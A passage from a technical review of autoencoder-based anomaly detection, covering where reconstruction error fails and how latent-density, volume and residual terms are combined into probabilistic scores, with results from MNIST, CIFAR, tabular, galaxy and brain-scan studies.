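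Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. On one cluster, the low-error area ended about where the data did. Levelling off seems more relevant than smoothness, the property the paper uses to separate sigmoid from ReLU. Softplus is infinitely smooth but still grows linearly, so it would extrapolate much like ReLU. If the hidden units level off, the decoder's outputs stay within a bounded region, so the error must eventually grow with distance. However, deep sigmoid networks are hard to train, so few people use them.

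### Between groups of normal data

Reconstruction error can also miss an anomaly that lies in a gap between groups of normal inputs. If a linear network P reproduces two normal inputs u and v, it also reproduces their sum, since P(u + v) = Pu + Pv = u + v. The same holds for every weighted sum of u and v, whether or not it resembles a normal input. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. They tested it on normal data that form two groups within a common plane. A linear network with a two-number code had an average error of 0.143 on normal test points and 0.136 on anomalies between the groups in that plane, with an AUROC of 0.456. A ReLU network with the same code size had errors of 0.244 and 1.624, with an AUROC of 1.

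Nonlinear networks can therefore avoid the problem, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do. A continuous decoder has a connected range, so if that range includes points in two separate clusters, it must also include points between them. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-dimensional code on two disconnected patches of the plane, and outliers midway between the patches had smaller reconstruction errors than some normal points. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, sigmoid networks behaved well outside a single cluster but produced a low-error band between two clusters. A substantial part of the band had lower errors than many normal points, though no point in it had a lower error than all the normal data.

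### Decoded images that beat every real digit

Bouman and Heskes tested whether this happens with images by training a convolutional autoencoder on some of the MNIST digits, with a code of only two numbers. A code this small rules out one popular explanation for well-reconstructed anomalies, that the network has learned to copy any input. It also let them search the latent space exhaustively on a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed the image through the whole autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

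With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data, the codes of 4 and 5 formed separate groups with 7 between them. The error generally rose with distance from the codes, but around (−4.2, −5.2), outside all three groups, there was an area of very low error. The image decoded from it shares some strokes with the training digits and resembles none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any normal digit was 8.47. (These must be sums over the 784 pixels, because the average squared difference between values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.)

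They repeated the search with 0 and 1 as the normal digits. A point between the two groups, at (0.535, −0.353), decoded to a mixture of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for normal digits was 1.61. Another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s where there were few training codes, decoded to a 1 with an unusual slant. That image is a valid 1, so a low error in such an area is sometimes correct generalisation.

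The ratios, roughly 600 and 70, are weak evidence of how often a detector fails in practice. The decoder produced the anomalous images, so they lie exactly in its range. Real digits never do, because two numbers cannot describe every detail of handwriting, and the normal digits' minimum error mostly measures those details. A decoded image of an ordinary 4 would probably also have a far lower error than any handwritten 4. The experiments show that such anomalies exist and that an adversary who knows the network could find them. Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for 4, 5 and 7 with its two-number code and tested it on the other seven digits as natural anomalies, where reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.866.

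Bouman and Heskes did not find the low-error areas in every run. Whether one appeared depended on the random seed and on which digits they chose as normal, and in some runs an area vanished in one training epoch and came back in the next. This worries them, since somebody who has only normal data can't tell whether a particular network has the defect. They advise searching for it after training, with a grid when the code is small and with gradient-based optimisation otherwise.

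### Natural anomalies with low error

Yoon and colleagues call the general phenomenon outlier reconstruction. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes it as a region of low error that extends beyond the training data, and *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* likewise observes that an autoencoder sometimes generalises so well that it reconstructs anomalies too. Yoon and colleagues propose a training method that suppresses outlier reconstruction, and they measured how plain autoencoders are affected by it on real and synthetic images. The table shows some of their results for reconstruction error alone.

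| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST without 8 | the digit 8 | 0.902 |
| MNIST without 9 | the digit 9 | 0.537 |
| MNIST without 1 | the digit 1 | 0.131 |
| MNIST | digits with the top or bottom half blacked out | 0.523 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | random pixels | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | images of one uniform grey | 0.006 |

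The result for random pixels shows that these networks have not just learned to copy their input. Their reconstruction error misses anomalous images that are made of familiar parts or are very simple. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures on digits to composition, arguing that the network learns to reproduce strokes and that strokes from other digits are enough to build a 1 or a 9, much as a 4 laid over a 7 looks like a 9. The network seems to reconstruct each part separately, whether or not the parts belong together.

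How well reconstruction error detects anomalies depends on the size of the code. For the held-out 9, the AUROC was 0.626 with two code numbers, 0.825 with eight, and 0.525 with 32. A larger code lets the decoder produce a wider range of outputs, including more anomalies, while a very small one reconstructs normal digits poorly as well. The best size depends on the anomalies, which a designer doesn't have in advance.

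Reconstruction error can also miss simple anomalies, because it measures how hard an image is to reproduce as well as how unfamiliar it is. Photographs always lose some detail in reconstruction, so a uniform grey image, which has no detail to lose, can have a lower error. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested it with blurred ones as anomalies. Its squared error under the strongest blur was almost nine times smaller than on the sharp originals, and its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133. A plain autoencoder failed for a different reason. It reproduced sharp and blurred images almost equally well, and its AUROC on the same tests was 0.568.

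These measurements show that reconstruction error misses natural anomalies, sometimes nearly all of them. They don't include the anomalies' positions in latent space, so they don't show that latent density would have caught the same anomalies.

### Low error with a distant code

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on images of the digit 0, then looked at other digits that it reconstructed well. The examples they show are plainly not zeros to a human eye, yet each has a lower error than at least 48% of the normal test images. Any threshold strict enough to flag one of them would also flag about half of all zeros. They saw the same behaviour in dense and convolutional networks of various depths and code sizes.

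They theorised that such digits, like B, lie close to the decoder range but at a point on it far from the training codes. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error, which improved detection in most of their tests. They picked the digits for display, so the 48% applies to hard cases rather than typical anomalies. On the same task, reconstruction error alone had an AUROC of 0.979 and missed only 8.8% of the anomalies at the threshold that accepts 95% of zeros.

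In *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2018), Zong and colleagues observe that some anomalies have ordinary reconstruction errors, so they also model the density of the latent codes. As Bouman and Heskes note, this assumes that anomalies fall in low-density regions of the latent space.

Both papers argue for using the latent space in a detector, but they concern anomalies whose codes are far from normal codes or in sparse regions. Neither is evidence that anomalies receive high-density codes, which is the failure that the point A = (0, 5) illustrates. For an anomaly like A, a latent term adds nothing, so the detector depends entirely on the reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes are sceptical of latent distances because they judge from their own experiments that anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data.

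### Why the two scores complement each other

One inequality covers both blind spots. Let a be an anomaly and x a normal input, and write r(a) and r(x) for the lengths of their residuals. Suppose the decoder never stretches a distance between codes by more than a factor L. One can travel from a to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x, and from there to x, so the triangle inequality gives

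‖a − x‖ ≤ r(a) + L ‖E(a) − E(x)‖ + r(x)

If x reconstructs well, the last term is small. An anomaly far from x, in the distance that the reconstruction error measures, must then have a large residual or a code some way from that of x. A has a large residual, and B has a distant code.

The guarantee is weak when L is large, because codes that are very close together can then decode to quite different images. The guarantee also covers only distance to individual normal codes, which a fitted density may not reflect. For example, the code for the mixture of a 0 and a 1 lay between two groups, and a single Gaussian fitted to both groups may well be densest there.

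Yamaç and colleagues measured, digit by digit, how far the two kinds of score complement each other in a trained network, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits. Of the 1s, 48.1% were flagged by the test on the code alone, about four fifths of the 1s that either test caught. Of the 8s, 75.8% were flagged by the image error alone and only 0.6% by the code alone.

In the running example the two scores split the input cleanly between them:

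| Point | Code | Squared Mahalanobis distance of the code | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1), an ordinary point | 3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A = (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B = (30, 0) | 30 | 100 | 0 |

The simplest way to use both scores is to give each its own threshold and flag an input if either score exceeds its threshold. If each threshold lets 97.5% of normal points pass, the detector flags about 5% of normal points. It accepts only points with |x₁| below 6.7 and |x₂| below 0.22, so the accepted region is a rectangle instead of an infinite strip. Both A and B lie far outside the rectangle.

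A rectangle is still a crude shape for Gaussian data. It excludes (6.9, 0), which is 2.3 standard deviations from the mean in one coordinate and at the mean in the other, but includes (6, 0.2), which is 2 standard deviations from the mean in both. Normal data are nearly four times as dense at (6.9, 0) as at (6, 0.2). To rank these points correctly, a detector has to add each point's two distances, each on its proper scale.

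## Deriving a combined score from a probability model

In the running example, the two coordinates of a normal point are independent Gaussians, so the density of normal data is a product of two one-dimensional densities. Minus twice its logarithm is a sum:

−2 log p(x) = x₁²/9 + x₂²/0.01 + constant

The code of x is x₁, so the first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the code. The decoder returns (x₁, 0), so the second term is the squared reconstruction error divided by its average on normal data. Ranking inputs by density therefore amounts to ranking them by the sum of the two scores, each in units of its variance on normal data. The constant is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

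| Point | x₁²/9 | x₂²/0.01 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1), an ordinary point | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (6.9, 0) | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
| (6, 0.2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A = (0, 5) | 0 | 2500 | 2500 |
| B = (30, 0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of normal points. The accepted region is an ellipse that contains (6.9, 0) but not (6, 0.2), the opposite of the rectangle. The ellipse covers about 6% less area than the rectangle for the same share of normal points. No region that holds 95% of normal points is smaller, so if anomalies were equally likely to appear anywhere, no other detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch more of them.

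Without the division by 0.01, the point (0, 0.8) would score 0.64 despite being eight standard deviations from the mean, while the ordinary point (3, 0.1) would score 1.01. Deriving the score from a probability model sets this weight, which designers otherwise choose by hand.

### The linear case

Tipping and Bishop turned principal component analysis into a probability model in 1999. Their model draws a code from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, multiplies it by an n × d matrix W, and adds the mean μ and independent noise of variance σ² in each of the n input coordinates. The inputs then follow a Gaussian with covariance WWᵀ + σ²I. This covariance has d principal directions with variances λ₁ to λ_d, and variance σ² in each of the other n − d directions. Because all these directions are perpendicular, the log density splits:

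−2 log p(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ²/λⱼ + ‖r‖²/σ² + constant

Here zⱼ is the coordinate of x − μ along the j-th principal direction, and r is the residual after subtracting all d components. The best-fitting σ² is the average variance of the directions that the code drops. The running example has n = 2, d = 1, λ₁ = 9 and σ² = 0.01.

Ruff and colleagues observe that methods such as principal component analysis have a probabilistic interpretation, in which a high reconstruction error usually indicates low density and vice versa. In the linear model, a high error implies a low density, but the converse does not hold in general, since B has zero error and a density e⁵⁰ times lower than that at the mean.

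*Probabilistic Auto-Encoder* (Böhm and Seljak, 2020) gives a reason to drop some directions rather than compute the Mahalanobis distance from the full n × n covariance. On average, a direction with variance λ contributes −½(1 + log 2πλ) to the log-likelihood, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Directions in which normal data hardly vary can therefore dominate the result even if they are irrelevant to whether an input is anomalous. Probabilistic principal component analysis avoids this by giving all the dropped directions one shared variance, but this hides the differences between them. For example, if two dropped directions have variances of 0.0001 and 0.0199, the shared variance is 0.01. An input displaced by 0.1 along the first direction is ten standard deviations from the mean, but it adds only 1 to the score.

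Industrial engineers used the two terms as separate alarms two decades before Tipping and Bishop's model. In process monitoring, the latent term is Hotelling's T² and the squared residual is the Q statistic. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) derived an approximate control limit for Q from the variances of the dropped directions, so an operator could watch two charts with separate limits, which again gives the rectangular region. Moghaddam and Pentland (1997), who worked on finding faces and other objects in images, called the two terms the distance in feature space and the distance from feature space. They divided the squared residual by the average variance of the dropped directions and added the result to the latent term, which gives the same score as probabilistic principal component analysis.

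The sum can miss anomalies in the latent term when the input has many more dimensions than the code. Suppose the model is exactly right, an image has 784 pixels, and its code has 16 numbers. On normal images, the latent term then averages 16 with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the residual term averages 768 with a standard deviation of 39. Being ten standard deviations out along one principal direction adds 100 to an image's latent term, which is about 18 of that term's standard deviations but only 2.5 of the total's. The sum might therefore miss an image that a separate threshold on the latent term would easily catch. The ellipse is still optimal under its assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, almost all of which lies off the decoder range. Anomalies like B are rare under that assumption but may be common in practice.

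### Curved decoder ranges

For a neural decoder, the log density has three terms:

log p(x) ≈ log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ) + log p(r)

Here z = E(x) is the code, r = x − D(z) is the residual, and J is the n × d matrix of the decoder's derivatives at z. The formula represents an input as a point D(z) in the decoder's range plus a displacement r perpendicular to that range. If the code and the displacement are independent in normal data, their joint density is the product of their densities, so their log-densities add.

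The first term is the latent log density. The last term is the log density of the residual r over the n − d directions perpendicular to the range. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², it equals −‖r‖²/2σ² plus a constant.

The middle term corrects for stretching. The latent density p(z) is probability per unit volume of code space, whereas the density of inputs is probability per unit area on the decoder range. The decoder maps a small box of codes with volume v to a patch of area v·√det(JᵀJ), so the same probability is spread over a different area. On the parabola of Šmídl and colleagues, the stretch factor is √(1 + 4z²), so the density of an input with code 1 is its latent density divided by about 2.2. In a normalizing flow, the code has as many dimensions as the input, J is square, and the correction becomes the log determinant that *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge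 in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) calls the volume term. A linear decoder stretches every region equally, which is why the term was part of the constant earlier.

Without the volume term, the score depends on an arbitrary choice of code. In the running example, if the code x₁ is replaced by its percentile among normal points, every code has the same latent density, so the latent term can no longer flag B. But the decoder then has to stretch the last small range of percentiles over a very large distance. The stretch factor at any point is 1/p(x₁), so the volume term equals log p(x₁), which is the information the latent term lost. The full formula therefore answers the objection that latent densities depend on the encoder. It still depends on how the inputs are expressed. For example, taking the logarithm of every pixel would change the ranking.

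The formula is exact for linear Gaussian data and approximate otherwise. It makes four assumptions:

- The encoder finds the code whose output is nearest to x, so that the residual is perpendicular to the decoder range. Training encourages this only near normal inputs.
- The range bends little over the length of the residual. If the range is a circle of radius R, the formula overstates the density at a distance e outside it by a factor of 1 + e/R. This is negligible for normal points, and for distant anomalies it is tiny beside the residual term.
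- No two codes produce the same output. Otherwise the density is a sum over all the codes that do.
- Residuals have the same distribution whatever the code.

*ARES* (2022) disputes the last assumption, finding that the normal size of the reconstruction error varies across the latent space. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 for some codes and 1 for others, a residual of 0.8 is extreme for the first group and ordinary for the second, so no single σ² suits both. *ARES* starts from the joint likelihood of residual and code, −log p(r | z) − log p(z), and replaces both terms with scores that depend on the region around the input's code.

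### Three detectors built on the formula

Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, 2018), Šmídl and colleagues, and Böhm and Seljak each built a detector on this decomposition, making different choices for each term.

| Detector | Latent density | Volume term | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidhorskyi and colleagues | Generalised Gaussian fitted to the codes | Kept | Histogram of residual lengths |
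| Šmídl and colleagues | Mixture learned during training | Kept | Gaussian with one variance |
| Böhm and Seljak | Normalizing flow fitted to the codes | Derived, then dropped | Gaussian with one variance per pixel |

#### Residual lengths from a histogram

For each test image x, Pidhorskyi and colleagues compute the density in these steps:

1. Encode x to z, decode it to D(z), and compute the decoder's Jacobian J at z.
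2. Factor J by singular value decomposition, J = USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions along the decoder range near D(z), and the diagonal entries of S are the stretch factors.
3. Divide p(z) by the product of the stretch factors, which equals √det(JᵀJ).
4. Take the part of the residual perpendicular to the columns of U and measure its length ρ. Read the probability density of that length from a histogram of the lengths on training data.
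5. Divide by the surface area of a sphere of radius ρ in n − d dimensions, on the assumption that noise of a given length is equally likely in every direction.
6. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 5, and flag x if the product is below a threshold.

The area in step 5 is proportional to ρ to the power n − d − 1. The paper gives the power as n − d, which makes little difference when n − d is in the hundreds. Using a histogram avoids assuming that residuals are Gaussian. The argument for treating the two factors as independent is that noise mostly pushes a point off the range rather than along it.

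The model is an adversarial autoencoder, trained with a reconstruction loss and two discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell two kinds of data apart. One discriminator pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian. The other pushes images decoded from random codes to look like the training images, because a decoder trained on reconstruction alone tends to produce blurry images that differ from the real ones.

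Their main test uses each MNIST digit in turn as normal data and other digits as anomalies, which make up 10% to 50% of the test set. The ranges below cover these proportions.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.928–0.938 | 23.7–24.7% |
| VAE, combined score | 0.952–0.959 | 17.0–18.8% |
| Adversarial autoencoder without the image discriminator, combined score | 0.952–0.956 | 18.6–20.7% |
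| Full method, combined score | 0.980–0.981 | 8.1–9.1% |

The full method misses about a third as many anomalies as reconstruction error on a plain autoencoder. However, roughly half the gain in AUROC comes from the image discriminator, since the combined score reaches only about 0.955 without it. The rest of the gain can't be attributed entirely to the score, because the networks were also trained differently.

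Their ablation, which keeps the full network and removes parts of the density, is a better test of the score. They report that the latent and residual parts are both essential to the complete score, and that the volume factor matters greatly when the latent part is used alone. This is direct evidence for combining the terms, but they present it only as a graph for MNIST. They also used labelled anomalies to choose the code size, although sizes from 16 to 64 gave similar results.

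On other datasets the results are mixed. On Coil-100, a set of object photographs, the AUROC was 0.968 with one category as normal data and 0.919 with seven, against 0.997 and 0.996 for a method built on a network pretrained on a large image collection. They point out that they trained from scratch on about 70 images per category. They also compared their detector with ODIN, which uses a classifier trained with labels. With CIFAR-100 photographs as normal data, their detector did better than the better of two ODIN versions on three sets of natural images (0.983 against 0.915 on one of them) but worse on a fourth (0.891 against 0.971). With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the better ODIN version did better on all four.

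The volume term is far too slow to compute for a trigger like the one at CMS. The Jacobian takes 20.4 milliseconds for a single image, or 0.55 milliseconds per image in batches of 512, and the singular value decomposition takes another 4 milliseconds.

#### Noise only off the range

Šmídl and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that noise moves points only in directions perpendicular to the decoder range. They argue, without proving it, that this assumption loses little generality. Noise along the range moves a point to another point on the range, which has its own code, so the latent density can account for it.

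Two slips in the paper could mislead anyone implementing it. It calls the off-range directions "tangent", but the tangent directions run along the range, and the noise is perpendicular to them. It also gives the determinant as the product of the squared singular values of J. That product is det(JᵀJ), but the density needs its square root, which is the product of the singular values themselves. A score that used the squares would count the volume term twice. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020), a later study with some of the same authors, correctly describes the decomposition as a part parallel to the range and a part orthogonal to it.

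The volume factor can be computed from the derivatives of either the decoder or the encoder, since the two would agree if the encoder exactly inverted the decoder on the decoder's range. In experiments by Šmídl and colleagues, the decoder version detected anomalies better, which they attribute to the encoder not being an exact inverse.

They compared the combined score with reconstruction error on ten tabular datasets, including breast-cancer measurements and telescope data. For each dataset and each of five random splits, they trained up to 280 autoencoders with different settings. Up to 10% of the training data were unlabelled anomalies. Every score then needs a way to choose among the models, and they tried two:

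- With labels, each score used the model that gave it the highest AUROC on the training data. The combined score won on all ten datasets.
- Without labels, reconstruction error used the model with the lowest training error, and the combined score used the one with the highest training likelihood. The combined score won on nine of the ten.

If the two scores were equally good, ten wins out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand experiments, so the direction of the result is credible for data of this kind. The result is harder to interpret, though, because the experiments used only anomalies rated as easy, on the grounds that harder ones lie where normal data are dense and might not count as anomalies. The comparison also had no latent-only score, so the improvement might come entirely from the latent density. In the unlabelled test, the two scores led to different model choices,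 so the result reflects the quality of the selection rule as well as the quality of the score.

On a breast-cancer dataset with eight features, reconstruction error performed about equally well at every code size tested. The combined score did best with codes of four to six dimensions and worse with smaller or larger ones, which suggests that these data lie near a lower-dimensional surface and that the split between range and residual is useful.

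Škvára and colleagues included the combined score as one option for scoring autoencoders in a much larger comparison of detectors, covering 40 tabular datasets and several image datasets. Many differences between the detectors' average ranks were not statistically significant. When they used labelled anomalies to choose models on tabular data, a one-class support vector machine ranked best, but they estimate that it would take another 51 datasets for its lead over a VAE to reach significance. Rankings based on ten datasets could therefore change considerably if different datasets were chosen.

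#### Summing over all codes

Böhm and Seljak start from a different place. They train an ordinary autoencoder, then fit a normalizing flow to its codes, which gives p(z). They also treat the decoder's output as the centre of a Gaussian over inputs, p(x | z), with a variance for each pixel equal to its average squared reconstruction error on held-out data. The density of x is then an integral over every code that could have produced it:

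p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

This integral has no closed form, so they use Laplace's method. They find the code z′ at which the integrand is largest, starting the search from E(x), and replace the integrand with a Gaussian bump that has the same height and curvature there. The integral of the bump is its height times its width. If σ is small and the same for every pixel, the width contributes −½ log det(JᵀJ) + d log σ, and collecting terms gives

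log p(x) ≈ log p(z′) − ½ log det(JᵀJ) − ‖x − D(z′)‖²/2σ² − ½(n − d) log(2πσ²)

The last two terms together are the log density of a Gaussian residual in n − d dimensions, so this is the same formula as for a curved range. The volume term can now also be explained by the integral, which is smaller where the decoder stretches codes far apart because only a small region of codes could have produced x.

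Numerical noise in the curvature estimate made the density less accurate, so they dropped the curvature term and kept the latent density plus the weighted residual. The simplified score is no longer a density over inputs, and it again depends on how the encoder scales its latent space. They found that using E(x) instead of searching for z′ also worked very well.

They trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and tested with four kinds of anomaly. They report results for the two parts of the combined score but not for the combined score itself. Each part uses the code size that suits it, 64 numbers for the latent density and four for the reconstruction error.

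| Anomalies | Latent density alone | Reconstruction error alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Omniglot handwritten characters | 0.981 | 0.916 |
| Clothing flipped left to right | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| Clothing flipped upside down | 0.891 | 0.880 |

As the code grows, the decoder learns to reproduce digits almost as well as clothes. The reconstruction error is more informative with fewer than 16 numbers in the code and soon becomes irrelevant with more than 16, so digits change from anomalies like A to anomalies like B. One could tune the weight between the two terms for each code size, but Böhm and Seljak wanted a method without tuning, so their results don't show whether the sum beats the better term alone.

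In the VAEs of Li and colleagues, MNIST digits did not get lower density than clothes under the fixed Gaussian prior. A flow fitted to the actual codes separates the same two datasets almost perfectly (0.997), which supports the view that the earlier overlap came largely from a prior that fits the codes poorly. The networks and code sizes differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later work in astronomy has often kept the flow and left out the residual. In *Autoencoding Galaxy Spectra II*, Liang, Melchior and colleagues (2023) compressed about 500,000 galaxy spectra to six numbers each and ranked them by latent density under a flow. Of the 100 least likely, 44 were blends, in which the light of two or more objects had mixed, and two were stars that the survey had labelled as galaxies. They kept only spectra that the autoencoder reconstructed well, and excluded the galaxies with the strongest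 emission lines because it often failed to reproduce them. A high residual removed a spectrum from the list, whereas a combined score would have moved it up. This rule makes sense if poor reconstructions mostly reflect known limits of the network, but it discards anomalies like A by design. They also caution that both the encoder and the flow are unreliable in sparse regions, so the exact density of an outlier may mean little. *Learning What's Real* (2026) also ranks galaxy images by −log p(z) under a flow, with no residual term.

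### The VAE's training bound

A VAE already contains a combined score. Its training maximises a lower bound on the log density of each input:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL

The first term is the average log density of x given codes drawn from the encoder's Gaussian, and KL is the divergence of that Gaussian from the prior. If the decoder has Gaussian noise of variance σ², the first term is minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The bound is therefore the VAE training loss with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The weight β in that loss equals 2σ², so choosing β sets the decoder's noise variance.

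The bound also includes the volume term, through the encoder's variances. Suppose the decoder is nearly linear over the width of the encoder's Gaussian and stretches the latent axes in perpendicular directions, by factors a₁ to a_d that are large compared with σ. The standard deviation that maximises the bound for latent dimension j is then σⱼ ≈ σ/aⱼ. The KL term contains −½ Σⱼ log σⱼ², which becomes Σⱼ log aⱼ plus a constant, and Σⱼ log aⱼ equals ½ log det(JᵀJ). The remaining parts of the bound reduce to ½‖μ‖², which is the latent score under the fixed prior, and the residual term. A score that uses only Σⱼ μⱼ², like the one CMS used in 2024, omits both the volume term and the residual.

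Duarte and colleagues note that the bound can fall well below the true log density. The gap is larger where the encoder's Gaussian poorly matches the codes that could have produced the input. Training improves this match only on normal data, so anomalies may well have a larger gap, which would raise their anomaly scores.

A tighter bound doesn't guarantee good detection, however. Böhm and Seljak quote an AUROC of 0.423, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, for a VAE with a tighter bound trained on clothing images and tested on MNIST digits. They attribute such failures to directions of very small variance, which can dominate a likelihood, and credit their own results to using an autoencoder to remove those directions before estimating the density.

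Zimmerer, Kohl and colleagues (2018), in *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, used the bound to look for lesions in brain scans. They objected that VAE-based medical detectors scored images by reconstruction error alone and so ignored unusual codes, which can indicate an anomaly even when the reconstruction is perfect. They trained their network simultaneously with the usual VAE loss and on context encoding, a task in which it restores an image after random squares have been overwritten. This task is meant to produce codes that capture more of the image's content.

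They scored each scan slice by the sum of the KL term and the reconstruction error. To locate a lesion within a slice, they multiplied each pixel's absolute reconstruction error by the size of the KL term's gradient with respect to that pixel, which measures how strongly the pixel affects the latent score. They trained on scans of 1,092 healthy people and tested on scans of 266 patients with brain tumours and 20 with strokes, with every slice reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

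The network had an AUROC of 0.95 on the tumour benchmark and 0.89 on the stroke benchmark, and it outperformed the other detectors they tried. Their comparison of the pixel scores is more informative about combining terms:

- The network trained only on context encoding did best with reconstruction error alone.
- The plain VAE did best with the KL gradient alone, and beat the context-encoding network.
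- The network trained on both tasks did best with the product of the two scores, which gave the best results overall.

Whether combining helped therefore depended on the training. A plain VAE performed better without the residual, a result that none of the derivations predicts. The healthy volunteers were aged 25 to 35 and shared one type of scanner, while most patients were older and came from several hospitals. Zimmerer and colleagues acknowledge that differences in age and image quality may have caused some false detections.

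Their product of pixel scores doesn't follow from the probability model. They chose multiplication because the two numbers have very different ranges. A product is high only where both factors are high, while a sum is high where either is. In the running example, the KL gradient is zero at A, whose code is at the centre of the prior, and the reconstruction error is zero at B. A product would give both points a score of zero, the lowest possible, whereas the log density gives A a score of 2500 and B a score of 100.

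## Adding latent distance and reconstruction error after training

Any trained autoencoder can supply a combined score without changes to the network. Denouden and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on normal data in the usual way.
2. Encode the training data and compute the mean and covariance matrix of the codes.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error for a held-out set of normal inputs, and note the standard deviation of each score.
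4. Score a new input x by the weighted sum

α · M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

M is the unsquared Mahalanobis distance of the code, and ℓ is the reconstruction error. The weight α is one over the standard deviation of M from step 3, and β is one over the standard deviation of ℓ. Setting the weights this way keeps one term from dominating the other just because its values are larger, and it requires no anomalous examples.

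In the running example, M is |x₁|/3, with a standard deviation of 0.60 on normal points, and the squared error has a standard deviation of 0.014. Normal points score 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A = (0, 5) scores 1,768 and B = (30, 0) scores 16.6, so a single threshold flags both. The score uses the same two quantities as the log density of the linear model, but it divides each by its standard deviation and adds an unsquared distance to a squared error, so it is a heuristic, not a likelihood.

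### Results on MNIST

Denouden and colleagues took each MNIST digit in turn as the normal class and tried ten code sizes, from 2 numbers to 798. They trained a separate convolutional autoencoder for each of the 100 combinations. The table shows FPR95 for some of them.

| Normal digit | Code size | Reconstruction only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.088 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 798 | 0.500 | 0.726 |
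| 1 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.272 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.998 | 0.202 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.998 | 0.625 |

The combined score had a lower FPR95 than reconstruction error in 88 of the 100 combinations. Its AUROC was higher in 75, lower in 23 and tied in two.

When 1 is the normal digit, reconstruction error alone is nearly perfect and the latent term only adds noise. For the other nine digits, the combined score won on both measures at every code size from 8 to 128, and its only losses were with codes of two or four numbers, or of 256 or more. A code of two numbers discards so much information that many anomalies probably land among the normal codes. The encoder's last convolutional stage outputs only 98 numbers, so a code of 256 or more is largely redundant. Its covariance matrix is probably close to singular, which would make the Mahalanobis distance unreliable.

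OOD papers usually count normal inputs as positives, but other figures from the same experiment suggest that these FPR95 values count anomalies as positives. For digit 8 with 64 code units, Denouden and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.596 and an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.942, supposedly with normal inputs as positives. Only a tenth of the test images are 8s, so a ranking with that AUROC could not reach 0.942 if the 8s were the positives. It could if the positives were the anomalies, which make up the other nine tenths. FPR95 would then be the share of normal digits flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies, and the 0.088 for digit 0 would be the share of zeros flagged, not the share of anomalies missed.

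This reading also explains the values of 1.000. Images of the digit 1 reconstruct very well, and they make up about 13% of the anomalies when 2 is the normal digit. A threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies has to catch most of the 1s, and a threshold that low also flags every 2. Adding the latent distance lowers the figure to 0.263, so many of the 1s must have unusual codes. Lower is better under both conventions, so the comparison between the scores holds either way.

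The combined score also depends less on the code size, which designers can't tune without example anomalies. With 9 as the normal digit and codes of 8 to 128 numbers, the combined score's FPR95 ranged from 0.093 to 0.263, while that of reconstruction error ranged from 0.506 to 0.814. The tables don't include results for latent distance alone, so they don't show how often the combined score beats it.

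### Training the density together with the autoencoder

Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, replace the Gaussian with a more flexible density and train it together with the autoencoder. They also report the two parts of the score separately.

Their density is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the numbers in the code one at a time, each from those before it:

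p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · … · p(z_d | z₁, …, z_{d−1})

The encoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1. For each one, a small network divides that interval into 100 bins and assigns each bin a probability. Masks remove the connections that would let the network use later numbers. All the parts train together on the loss

‖x − D(E(x))‖² − λ log p(E(x))

The second term also trains the encoder. Abati and colleagues show that its average equals the KL divergence between the true and modeled distributions of codes, plus the entropy of the true distribution. The encoder therefore learns codes that are easy to predict and less spread out. The weight λ has to stay moderate, because at λ = 100 the reconstructions of different 7s became nearly identical.

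An input's score is the sum of its latent distance and reconstruction error, each rescaled by its minimum and maximum over a reference set. For images, the reference set is a held-out 10% of the normal training data. For the ShanghaiTech videos, it is the test sequence, so a frame's score depends partly on the anomalies in the rest of its video.

Abati and colleagues report the following AUROCs. The image results are averages over ten tasks, each with one class as normal.

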